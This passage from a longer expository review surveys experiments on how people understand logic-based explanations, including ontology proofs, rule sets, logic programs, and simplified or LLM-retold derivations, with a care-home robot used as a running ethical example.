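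In the notation of description logic, the first premise is A ⊑ ∃r.⊤ and the conclusion is A ⊑ ⊥. The proof takes only two inferences, but a reader can easily miss why it needs the first premise. "Has only rs that are Bs and Cs" is also true of something that has no rs, so without the first premise an A could exist if it had no rs.

In the first study, 16 university students who knew some logic read four medical proofs, one of which concluded that amputating a finger counts as amputating the whole hand. The proofs came as text or as trees, in long and short versions. Students rated the short versions easier in both formats. When they ranked all four versions, short trees had the best median rank (1.5) and long texts the worst (3.5). These ratings and rankings were opinions, and the familiar content was a problem because some students spotted the suspicious premise without looking at the proof.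 The later studies therefore used invented content.

The second study tested 101 people online to see whether a general reasoning test predicted how well they handled logic. They had to decide which statements followed from a set of premises and which could fill a gap in a proof. They averaged 16 out of 24 points, and the reasoning test explained 30% of the variation in their scores.

The third study had 173 participants, about 61% of whom had never worked with propositional logic. The participants read sentences such as "Every woal is munted only with luxis that are kakes". An earlier paper on the same study, *In the Hand of the Beholder* (Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2021), describes the questions in more detail. Participants had to, for example, choose a correct replacement for one of the proof's deductions or find the mistakes in a summary. Each question offered six answers plus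 "none of these" and "I don't know".

Participants averaged 2.36 out of 12. If each question had a single right answer, guessing would have earned about 1.7 points. The half with higher scores on the reasoning test averaged 2.87 and the other half 1.9. Participants scored no higher with trees than with text, and no higher with interactive versions, which let readers reveal a proof gradually, than with static ones. They nevertheless ranked trees as more comprehensible than text.

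The questions were too hard to test the formats well, because a real difference between formats may not show up when most people score close to the bottom. In the fourth study, 108 people answered six questions about simpler proofs, with letters in place of nonsense words. They averaged 2.30 points, or 38% of the maximum, compared with 20% in the third study, even though they did worse on the reasoning test. Scores on the reasoning test no longer predicted scores on the proofs, so the researchers did not test whether trees or text suited particular readers.

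Some participants may not have tried hard. Everyone in a study received the same payment, and several people finished the larger studies in under 15 minutes. But 15 people in the third study commented that it was difficult, and only three said the proofs were easy to understand. Alrabbaa and colleagues remark that a logic-based method can be "explainable by design" and still produce explanations that laypeople do not understand.

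Everyone in the third and fourth studies saw a proof, so nobody knows how they would have done with the premises alone. The low scores therefore don't show that the proofs were useless. The researchers propose comparing people with and without proofs in future work, and expect this to have a larger effect than the choice of format.

### Longer rules and new concepts

In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) measured how long people took to check a recommendation against a set of rules. The rules concerned the diets and medicines of imaginary aliens, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. One rule might define an alien as "windy" if it was coughing or checking the news, and another might recommend fruit and grains for windy aliens at weekends.

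Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, repeated the experiments with new participants and added two tasks. In one, participants predicted the recommendation themselves. In the other, a counterfactual task, they decided whether the recommendation's correctness would change if one fact about the alien were different.

The table shows the estimated number of seconds that each change added to a correct answer. The ranges cover the food and medicine scenarios.

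| Change to the rules | Narayanan and colleagues | Lage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.3–3.8 | 1.0–1.2 |
| One more term in each recommendation | 1.3–1.7 | 1.6–2.4 |
| One more new concept | 4.6–8.4 | 5.9–6.0 |
| One more repetition of each condition | 2.1–2.4 | 0.9–1.9 |
| Defining new concepts on separate lines instead of spelling them out where needed | 11.8–15.3 | 7.9–13.0 |

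New concepts slowed people down in both scenarios of both studies. Repeated conditions had a much weaker effect, which was not statistically significant in either scenario of the 2019 study.

The last row surprised the researchers, who had expected separate definitions to save time. They suggest that putting a definition on its own line may make the rules harder to scan, since the reader has to find two relevant lines instead of one. Logic programs contain many such definitions. In the care robot's program, for example, "informed refusal" has its own rule, which a reader has to look up to check the duty to notify.

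These changes had little effect on accuracy. In 2019 none had a significant effect. In the 2018 medicine scenario, people made slightly more mistakes as the rules got longer and slightly fewer as the number of new concepts rose, perhaps because these made them concentrate. However, the researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed, and they excluded anyone who failed the practice questions. In 2019 that exclusion and a check for very slow answers left 367 of 900 people. The results therefore describe people who could already do the task and had time to do it carefully. In pilot tests, people were much less accurate when asked to hurry. That finding is a better guide to how a busy nurse might do.

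The type of question affected accuracy much more than the complexity of the rules did. In the 2019 experiments on length, the odds of answering a counterfactual question correctly were about a fifth to a quarter of the odds of correctly predicting a recommendation.

### Recognising what a program means

Studies of logic programs have found that length is a poor guide to difficulty. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, define the comprehensibility of a program as the average accuracy with which people can apply it to new cases after studying it briefly. In their first experiment, in 2016, 78 cognitive science students who had taken a course in Prolog read four programs about family relationships. Each program defined a relation called only "p". One was:

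```
p(X,Y) if father(X,Y)
p(X,Y) if mother(X,Y)
p(X,Y) if father(X,Z), p(Z,Y)
p(X,Y) if mother(X,Z), p(Z,Y)
```

This defines an ancestor. The first two rules cover parents, and the other two say that a parent of an ancestor is also an ancestor. The students answered seven questions about each program, and gave p a meaningful name either before or after doing so. Those who named it correctly got more answers right:

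| Relation | Correct name | Incorrect name |
|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 6.68 | 5.15 |
| Grandparent | 6.56 | 5.04 |
| Great-grandparent | 6.76 | 5.78 |
| Ancestor | 5.75 | 3.08 |

Recognising a relation may make the questions easier, because the reader can use what she already knows about grandparents instead of working through the rules. More skilled students may also simply have been better at both tasks. In a pilot test with 16 computer science students, some wrote names for the relations without being asked before they answered, which suggests they found naming them useful.

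The students averaged about 6.2 out of 7 on the program for great-grandparents, even though it was the longest, with eight rules in its full version. They averaged only about 4.2 on the ancestor program, which has half as many rules. The last two rules of the ancestor program are recursive: they use p to define p. Everyone saw this program last, so tiredness may have contributed to the low scores.

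Some students saw shorter versions of the programs, which defined "parent" once and reused it. This barely helped. The only possible benefit was for the great-grandparent relation, under one combination of conditions, and it was not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

In a second experiment, participants had to learn a relation in an invented branch of chemistry. They could not work it out from examples, but applied it correctly once they saw the definition a computer had learned. A logic program can therefore teach people something they would struggle to discover themselves, at least when the definition is short.

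### When a correct explanation does harm

Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, found that explanations from a learned program can also make people worse at a task. They measured the effect of an explanation as

effect = accuracy after studying the explanation − accuracy after learning from examples alone

The explanation is harmful if the result is negative, even if every rule in it is correct.

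The experiments used noughts and crosses and a disguised version called the Island Game, in which players win by occupying all three territories on an island or three territories with the same resource. Participants chose moves in 15 positions, trained on nine more, and then chose moves in another 15. During training, everyone saw which moves were correct, but only some also saw explanations based on rules that a computer had learned.

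The rule for winning in two moves is fairly simple. The player makes a move that leaves her with two pairs and her opponent with none, where a pair is two marks in a line whose third square is empty. The opponent can block only one pair, so she wins with the other. The rule for winning in three moves is harder to apply. She has to find a move that gives her exactly one pair, imagine the position after the opponent blocks it, and check that the two-move rule then applies.

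Explanations helped when they fell within what Ai and colleagues call a cognitive window, and people who received explanations outside it did significantly worse than those who had learned by themselves. The window has two limits. The first concerns learning the rules. If a learner has to consider too many possible sets of rules, her working memory cannot cope. For programs with n rules, the researchers calculate the number of possibilities as

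mⁿ · p^((1+j)n)

where m is the number of templates for a rule, p the number of concepts and j the maximum number of conditions in a rule. With one template, ten concepts and two conditions, there are 1,000 possibilities for one rule and a million for two.

The second limit is that an explanation helps only if applying it takes less mental work than solving the problem with just the basic rules of the game. The researchers estimate this work by counting the symbols a computer handles when it runs the program. A board with nine squares counts as 10, one for the board and one for each square, and finding one legal move counts as 34. These counts can be used to compare programs, but a person who sees two pairs at a glance does not process a board one symbol at a time.

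*Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) applies both limits to teaching people a series of concepts, and still presents them as a conjecture.

### Why a convincing rule may not be a clear one

*On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2019) defines one rule as more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when applying it to new cases, and as more plausible if people are more likely to accept it. The researchers tested plausibility by showing online workers pairs of rules, one long and one short, and asking which seemed more plausible. For example, a long rule might classify a mushroom as edible based on its gills, stalk, ring and spores, and a short one based on its smell alone.

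The workers tended to prefer longer rules about mushrooms and about the quality of life in cities, but length made no significant difference for rules about traffic accidents and films. The correlations between length and plausibility, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, were 0.37 for mushrooms, 0.20 for cities, 0.05 for traffic and −0.01 for films.

Some workers may have misunderstood "and", which in a rule means that both conditions must hold. People sometimes read it as adding groups together, as in "she invited friends and colleagues". Fürnkranz and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with a quiz that included questions about "and". The preference for longer rules disappeared for cities but remained for mushrooms, at 0.28. The share of workers who failed the quiz rose from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms. Many people had thus been judging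 how plausible rules were without showing that they could read them correctly.

An ethical rule can gain plausibility in the same way. Suppose the care home's managers rewrite their night-time rule so that a refusal counts as informed if it is night and the resident is an adult, has lived in the home for a month and has refused the dose clearly. The new rule looks more thorough than the original and covers fewer cases, but it does not require anyone to have told her the risks. A relative could find it convincing and still be unable to say what the robot would do if a resident refused a vital drug at two in the morning.

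### Why derivations are hard to follow

Limited working memory is the most obvious explanation for these difficulties. Lage and colleagues cite George Miller's estimate that people can hold about seven items in mind, where an item can be a familiar group such as the letters "CIA". The experiments support this explanation mainly for rules that people have to remember. In the Island Game, participants had to apply the rules after the explanations had disappeared, and they did worse with complicated rules. The alien rules stayed on the screen, and extra lines slowed participants down but hardly reduced their accuracy. However, participants in the third proof study did very badly even though they could see the proof while they answered, so forgetting the text cannot fully explain the difficulty.

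Particular steps may be difficult even in a short derivation. Alharbi, Howse and colleagues, in *The Efficacy of OWL and DL on User Understanding of Axioms and Their Entailments* (2017), tested 60 students who were new to ontologies. Each question listed 14 statements about mythical creatures, such as "all Demons are Elves" and "no Elf is a Nisse", written either with English keywords or in logical symbols. The students had to tick the conclusions that held. Some conclusions only restated one line, while others combined two, such as "no Demon is a Nisse". The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the keyword group first:

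| Conclusion | Restates one line | Combines two lines |
|---|---|---|
| All X are Y | 90 / 90 | 79 / 63 |
| No X is a Y | 82 / 83 | 70 / 57 |
| Xs chase only Ys | 88 / 92 | 68 / 82 |
| Xs chase at least one Y | 86 / 93 | 71 / 80 |
| Only Xs chase things | 84 / 80 | 64 / 68 |
| Things chase only Ys | 81 / 83 | 59 / 83 |

Requiring a single inference lowered accuracy in almost every case. Part of the drop may come from searching, because students had to find the right two statements among the 14, whereas a derivation would have identified them. If a reader had an independent 80% chance of understanding each step in a chain of ten, they would understand the whole chain only about 11% of the time. Real steps are not independent, but the calculation shows how moderately difficult steps can make a long chain hard to follow.

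The evidence on negation is weaker. Among students who used symbols, "No X is a Y" had the lowest accuracy of any conclusion that combined two lines. In the keyword group it came third out of six. Both groups also did worst on this form when they had to reject conclusions that did not follow, with 78% correct. Alharbi and colleagues did not set out to test negation, and the symbols for this form are more complicated than those for "All X are Y", so the notation may be responsible for the errors. None of these experiments tested default negation, where the reader also has to accept that the program found no way to derive something.

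Ai and colleagues' work suggests one reason people might have trouble following nested "not" conditions. An earlier program for noughts and crosses used these conditions to define a two-move win, which requires checking that the opponent has no good reply. Ai and colleagues' program counts pairs instead, which is less demanding by their measure. A player can see a pair on the board, but she has to go through the opponent's replies to establish that none is good.

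Unfamiliar terms probably also make derivations harder to follow. Students did better when they could connect "p" to a relation they knew, and some participants in the third proof study complained that the nonsense words overloaded them. Replacing the words with letters may have contributed to the better results in the fourth study, but the researchers also simplified the proofs.

Familiar words can also mislead. In Alharbi and colleagues' experiment, the groups differed most on "Things chase only Ys", where students who saw the English keyword "Range" did much worse than those who saw symbols. The researchers suspect that some students took "Range" to mean exactly the things that get chased, when it only limits what can be chased. Readers could similarly misread the care robot's "informed refusal".

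### From ontologies and aliens to ethical decisions

Ethical derivations may be easier to follow than these materials in some respects. A nurse reading a derivation about one resident already knows what a refusal is and does not have to learn a term like "kake". Fürnkranz and colleagues describe a study by Hiva Allahyari and Niklas Lavesson (2011) in which 100 students rated larger models as more understandable than smaller ones in a field they knew something about, but less understandable in a field they did not. These were ratings of understanding, so the students may have been responding partly to how convincing the models seemed.

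People can also use prior knowledge instead of following the derivation. The students in the first proof study who spotted a strange premise did not need to read further. This shortcut would help with the managers' original night-time rule, which is plainly odd. It would help less when the robot's conclusion looks right, because a nurse who already agrees with the conclusion has little reason to check the derivation.

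The results also depend heavily on the reader. The 16 students in Muggleton and colleagues' pilot test had a strong background in logic and Prolog, and 13 of them answered every question correctly. An engineer who maintains the care robot is more like these students than like the online participants who averaged 2.36 points out of 12. A resident's relatives probably have no more training in logic than those participants, though they have a stronger reason to concentrate.

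Every question in these experiments had a correct answer that the researchers knew. Some questions about an ethical derivation are like this, such as whether the duty to notify follows from the robot's rules. Whether the rules are right is a different kind of question, and someone could correctly answer every question of the first kind without noticing anything wrong with the rules. The counterfactual task is probably the closest to what Ann's daughter needs, since she wants to know what would have to change for the calls to stop. In Lage and colleagues' experiments, people also made the most mistakes on this task.

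## Experiments on shortening derivations

Designers can shorten explanations for readers who struggle with full derivations. Answering a contrastive question shortens an explanation by leaving out the reasons that an action shares with its alternative. Other methods simplify the derivation itself, and a few researchers have tested the results on people.

### Removing and grouping details

Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026), in *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, tested two ways to simplify an answer set program before a tool explains its conclusions. Removal deletes a detail, and clustering replaces several details with one. Both are forms of abstraction, which simplifies a derivation but keeps its conclusion. Their example is a program that decides whether a flower has a scent:

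```
needs_water if habitat_water
needs_water if habitat_mud
scent if spiky, needs_water, head_larger_than_leaf
```

The program has to classify three flowers:

| Leaves | Habitat | Head | Scent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiky | Water | Larger than leaf | Yes |
| Spiky | Mud | Smaller than leaf | No |
| Spiky | Sand | Larger than leaf | No |

All three have spiky leaves, so the leaves cannot explain why only one has a scent, and removal deletes that condition. Water and mud both lead to needs_water, so clustering merges them. The simplified program is:

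```
needs_water if habitat_water_or_mud
scent if needs_water, head_larger_than_leaf
```

To state when such a change is safe, let P be the program, F the facts about one flower, AS the answer sets and m the mapping that makes the changes. The simplification is acceptable if, for every flower in the chosen set,

m(AS(P ∪ F)) = AS(m(P) ∪ m(F))

Simplifying the program's conclusions gives the same result as drawing conclusions from the simplified program, but this is guaranteed only for the chosen set. A fourth flower with smooth leaves, a watery habitat and a large head would have no scent under the original program but would have one under the simplified version.

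In the experiment, participants learned to classify flowers, mushrooms and cacti. For each kind, they saw two examples with explanations, then classified six new specimens without any. The explanations came from xclingo, and the full version for one cactus had seven lines. The table compares each group with the one that received full explanations:

| Explanation | People | Accuracy | Answer time |
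|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 19 | – | – |
| Clustering | 19 | Higher (p = 0.009) | No significant difference reported |
| Removal | 15 | No significant difference reported | No significant difference reported |
| Both | 44 | Higher (p = 0.016) | Shorter (p = 0.018) |

The paper gives a total of 99 participants, although these groups add up to 97.

Saribatur and colleagues conclude that clustering improves understanding and removal reduces effort. The evidence for removal is indirect. People who received both changes answered faster than those who received clustering alone (p = 0.017), but removal alone produced no reported reduction in answer time. Only 15 people received removal alone, so the experiment could easily have missed a reduction.

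The result for accuracy is also fragile. The overall test for differences between the four groups gave p = 0.049, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. The pairwise comparisons appear to be uncorrected, and a strict correction for all six possible pairs would raise the p-value for clustering from 0.009 to 0.054.

The type of explanation had no significant effect on people's confidence in their answers or on how useful they found the explanations. Participants had some sense of when they were right, since their mean confidence was 80 out of 100 for correct answers and 69 for wrong ones. They correctly classified 82% of the specimens that belonged to a category but only 70% of those that did not. Ann's daughter is asking the harder kind of question, because she wants to know when the robot would have no duty to call.

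The experiment did not test default negation either. Saribatur and colleagues wrote the one negative condition in the cactus program with strong negation, because xclingo does not explain default negation. Nobody knows whether clustering would help a reader follow a default-negation step such as "there is no evidence that anyone told Ann the risks".

### Leaving out steps and rules

Removal and clustering change the program. Blom, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable agency*, left the program alone and cut the record of its reasoning. They worked with Consensus, a logic-based system that detects events such as illegal fishing from ships' tracking signals and written reports. Its proof traces suit an engineer looking for errors but are too complex for most other users. Three rules shorten them:

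| Rule | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| Flatten Logic | Restatements of given facts, and steps that only join statements with "and" |
| Flatten Rules | The general rules that connect premises to a conclusion |
| Filter Knowledge | Background knowledge about the subject |

One trace explains why the system predicts a blizzard in Alaska. It states that the National Weather Service has forecast high winds, then that high winds have therefore been forecast. It does the same for cold, humidity and snow, then joins the four forecasts one at a time. Flatten Logic deletes this repetition. Flatten Rules also deletes a footnote stating that blizzards are likely when the four conditions occur together, which leaves only a list of forecasts.

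Blom and colleagues analysed ratings from 111 people recruited online. Each person saw up to six pairs of explanations, one longer than the other, and rated both for qualities such as completeness and trustworthiness on a seven-point scale. People generally rated the longer explanation higher. Applying all three rules gave a mean satisfaction score of 4.95, compared with 6.24 for Flatten Logic alone.

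The longest explanations were an exception. Satisfaction did not differ significantly between untouched traces (5.14) and traces after Flatten Logic (5.57), and 65% of the people who compared them found nothing helpful in the extra text. The paper reports no significant difference on any question for this pair, but its appendix gives p = 0.018 in favour of the untouched trace for both detail and completeness. People may have thought the repetitive version more thorough without finding it more satisfying.

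Participants wanted to see the general rules that Flatten Rules deleted. One wrote that an explanation of a fog forecast seemed disjointed without the rule that connected the weather conditions to fog. Participants wanted background knowledge in some explanations but not in others. They did not need to be told that 35 degrees is more than 25 in an explanation of a heatwave, but one found the humidity level useful in an explanation of asthma attacks during a thunderstorm.

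Five people with a defence background gave similar answers. One valued the definition behind a prediction that a ship called the Sea Witch was fishing illegally. Under the system's rule, a ship counts as fishing illegally if it is transferring cargo to another vessel at sea without authorisation to transfer fish. As the expert pointed out, this "needn't involve any actual fish", so a reader who knew only the facts could not have guessed why they supported the conclusion.

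These results do not necessarily contradict the finding that simplified explanations help, because the two experiments measured different things. Blom and colleagues asked people how satisfied they were, and acknowledge that they did not test whether the explanations helped anyone make a decision. Saribatur and colleagues tested what people could do after reading, and found that accuracy differed between groups while ratings of usefulness did not, so readers' opinions would have been a poor guide to which version worked.

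The methods also delete different material. Removal takes out conditions that make no difference within a set of cases, while Flatten Rules deletes the statement a reader needs to get from the facts to the conclusion.

### Letting readers explore a proof

A tool can also let readers choose how much of a derivation to see. In *On the Eve of True Explainability for OWL Ontologies*, Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues (2022) describe additions to the ontology editor Protégé that show the conclusion first. Readers can click on it to see the statements that support it, and continue down to the premises.

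The tool offers proofs at different levels of detail. Alrabbaa and colleagues compared short proofs, which eliminate one or more terms at each step, with detailed ones for conclusions from real ontologies. The detailed proofs were 90% larger on average. Their steps were 10% less complex on average, but their most complex step scored 29% higher. This suggests that some apparently simpler steps in the short proofs concealed difficult inferences, which a reader would not see even after opening every step.

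*Explorable Proofs* (Kambhamettu, Crichton and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that lets readers try a mathematical proof on examples. One example is the theorem that x² − 1 is not prime for any integer x greater than 2. One can prove this by factoring the expression into (x − 1)(x + 1) and noting that both factors are greater than 1. A reader who wonders why x has to be greater than 2 can move a slider to 2. The expression becomes 3, which is prime, and the tool marks the steps that no longer hold. The factoring proof fails here because x − 1 is now 1. The reader can also click a statement to see which earlier steps it depends on and which later ones use it.

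A language model translates the written proof into Lean, and the tool runs the Lean version on the number the reader chooses. The numbers in the worked example come from that run, but a language model writes the sentences around them.

Sixteen computer science students tested the tool. Each studied two related theorems with it and two others with a written proof and a chatbot, then answered questions from memory. They averaged 2.59 out of 3 for correctness after using the tool and 1.67 after using the written proof and chatbot (p = 0.001). An instructor who did not know which method each student had used preferred the descriptions students wrote after using the tool in 77.5% of comparisons for one task and 90% for the other. The tool did not significantly affect how well students put a proof's scrambled steps in order.

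On average, the students tried 10.8 examples with the tool but asked the chatbot only 2.8 questions. Kambhamettu and colleagues suggest that quick access to examples may have caused much of the improvement. The experiment was small, the proofs were short, and no comparison condition offered only the written proof. Most of the students had considerable experience with proofs, so the results may not apply to a resident's family.

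Still, the approach suits logic programs, which a computer can run again with different facts. Ann's daughter could add the fact "someone told Ann the risks" and see the duty to notify disappear. The program would work out the answer to a counterfactual question for her, the type on which readers of the alien rules made the most mistakes. She would still have to think of adding that fact.

An interactive tool can also mislead readers. On one of the four proofs in the study, the software missed 3 of the 22 dependencies between steps. Kambhamettu and colleagues warn that readers may trust the tool's errors more because it relies on a formal proof.

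### Retelling a derivation in prose

A more familiar way to shorten a derivation is to have a language model explain it. A program gives the model each step as structured data, usually the conclusion, the rule and the premises, with instructions about the audience and length. Eiter and colleagues mention early work in which a model also translates the user's question into a form that an answer set tool can process. The logic program still makes the decision, so the model only has to report the reasons. The model can fail by leaving out a reason or adding one that the derivation does not contain.

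*ProofTeller* (Jobanputra, Kovtunova et al., 2025) tested nine language models on 150 proofs about biology, recipes and drones. The models had to pick out up to three key steps, summarise the proof and write a short message for a particular reader, such as a drone pilot. In one proof, a damaged rotor and a risk of physical damage lead to a warning of drone damage, then to a general warning, and finally to "warning level 5". A person wrote that a propeller had detached and the drone was unbalanced. One model wrote that a warning of drone damage had triggered a warning level of 5, from which the pilot would learn almost nothing about what was wrong.

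Most models chose key steps much closer to the conclusion than people did. Jobanputra and colleagues measured each step's distance from the conclusion on a scale from 0 (the conclusion itself) to 1 (the deepest premise). People's choices averaged about 0.4 overall and at least 0.5 for drones.

Five people then rated texts by four of the models and by human writers. Faithfulness means that the proof supports every statement in the text. For summaries, coverage means that the text includes all the key steps.

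| Writer | Summary: faithfulness | Summary: coverage | Message: faithfulness | Message: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.80 | 4.80 | 4.96 | 4.47 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4.00 | 4.60 | 4.24 | 4.33 |
| Mistral 3.2 24B | 3.86 | 4.63 | 4.11 | 4.19 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.00 | 3.84 | 4.44 | 3.46 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.76 | 3.65 | 3.67 | 3.69 |

Llama 3.1 8B repeatedly described two classes as equivalent when the proof showed only that one contained the other. The same mistake would turn "every refusal at night counts as informed" into "a refusal is informed only if it happens at night".

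All of these models are far behind the best ones available in late 2026, so their scores are weak evidence of how well a current model would do. The form of the input also matters, as *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (2026) shows for explanations of decisions in two optimisation problems. The model's explanations were on average 84% complete for one problem and 85% for the other when it received a graph showing how the reasons were connected, but 64% and 69% when it received only a set of conflicting constraints. Explanations with fewer than five reasons could be complete without the graph, so a model might retell Ann's short derivation well and still leave gaps in a longer one.

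A complete retelling may still teach the reader nothing. *LLM-Generated Explanations Do Not Suffice for Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2025) measures whether explanations help people more than examples alone do, the stricter test that Ai and colleagues used for the Island Game. Earlier systems had passed it with hand-written templates, but, as the title states, explanations written by language models were not enough.

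### Checking the retelling

The safest way to prevent invented reasons is to restrict what the writing component can do. In *Template-based Explainable Inference over High-Stakes Financial Knowledge Graphs*, Colombo and Ceri (2025) analyse a set of business rules in advance to find a finite number of reasoning patterns, then generate explanations from these patterns. They report that the text is about as good as a language model's and that the method guarantees correct and complete explanations. *Moxia* (2026) describes a mathematics system that records each step as it calculates. The component that displays the explanation can read only that record and contains no language model, so it cannot add a step.

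If an explanation is written in free prose, a designer could require every sentence to cite a line of the derivation. Software could then reject citations of lines that do not exist and list the lines that the text never cites. It would be harder to check that each sentence means the same as the line it cites. The sentence "Nobody told Ann the risks" could cite the line "there is no evidence that anyone told Ann the risks" and pass these checks, although it claims more than the robot knows.

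Omissions are harder to judge than inventions, because a short account has to omit something. The five raters of the summaries in *ProofTeller* had an agreement score of 0.81 for faithfulness but only 0.44 for coverage, where 1 is perfect agreement. People can usually agree that a summary contains a statement that isn't in the proof, but they agree less about which parts of the proof a summary needs.

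### The reason somebody would have contested

For an ethical decision, a shortened account can be accurate and still leave out the one reason that somebody would have disputed. Take the case where the managers' night-time rule counts Ann's refusal of a vital dose as informed, so the robot does not call the nurse. Three of the methods could produce these accounts:

| Method | Account given to the daughter | What is missing |
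|---|---|---|
| Removal, based on cases from the night shift | Ann's refusal was informed because she refused | The time of day |
| Flatten Rules | Ann refused the dose at night, so the robot did not call | The rule about refusals at night |
| One-sentence retelling | The robot did not call because Ann's refusal was informed | Why her refusal counted as informed |

Deleting "night" would pass the formal test for removal, because "night" is true in every case from the night shift and deleting it changes none of the conclusions. The retelling would also meet Jobanputra and colleagues' coverage standard for short messages, which requires the conclusion and at least one main reason. A model that favours steps near the conclusion is especially likely to write such a sentence, because the faulty rule is further down, next to the facts.

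A detail that never varies is irrelevant to classifying flowers, but in an ethical policy it may be what people object to. If the robot puts safety above privacy in every decision, that ranking cannot explain why it called the nurse about one resident and not another. Removal could therefore delete the ranking, although a resident who values her privacy would want to challenge it.

Clustering is less risky if the merged term lists its members, as "water or mud" did in the flower example. A relative who reads that the home accepts refusals "in writing or at night" can still object to the second part, which a shorter label such as "accepted refusal" would hide.

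The Sea Witch example shows the same problem in a real system's output. The longer explanation states that both ships had been stationary for more than three hours, the other vessel was a refrigerated cargo ship, and they met more than 40 kilometres from shore. The system's rules require all three conditions, but the shortest explanation omits them. A captain who could prove that his ship had been moving would not learn from the shortest explanation that this undermined the accusation.

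Showing everyone the full derivation would not solve the problem, because a disputed reason is also easy to miss among 65 linked statements. A designer could mark some statements that no shortening method may delete, such as rankings of values, exceptions to duties, and conclusions that rest on a missing record. Choosing them is an ethical decision, and the managers who wrote the night-time rule might not think to mark it. The layers that Blom and colleagues generate would let the daughter move from a short account to a fuller one, but she would have a reason to do so only if something in the short account made her suspicious.

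None of these experiments included a faulty ethical rule. To measure the risk that shortening hides such a rule, researchers could plant one in a derivation, give some people the full version and others a shortened version, and count how many in each group find it.
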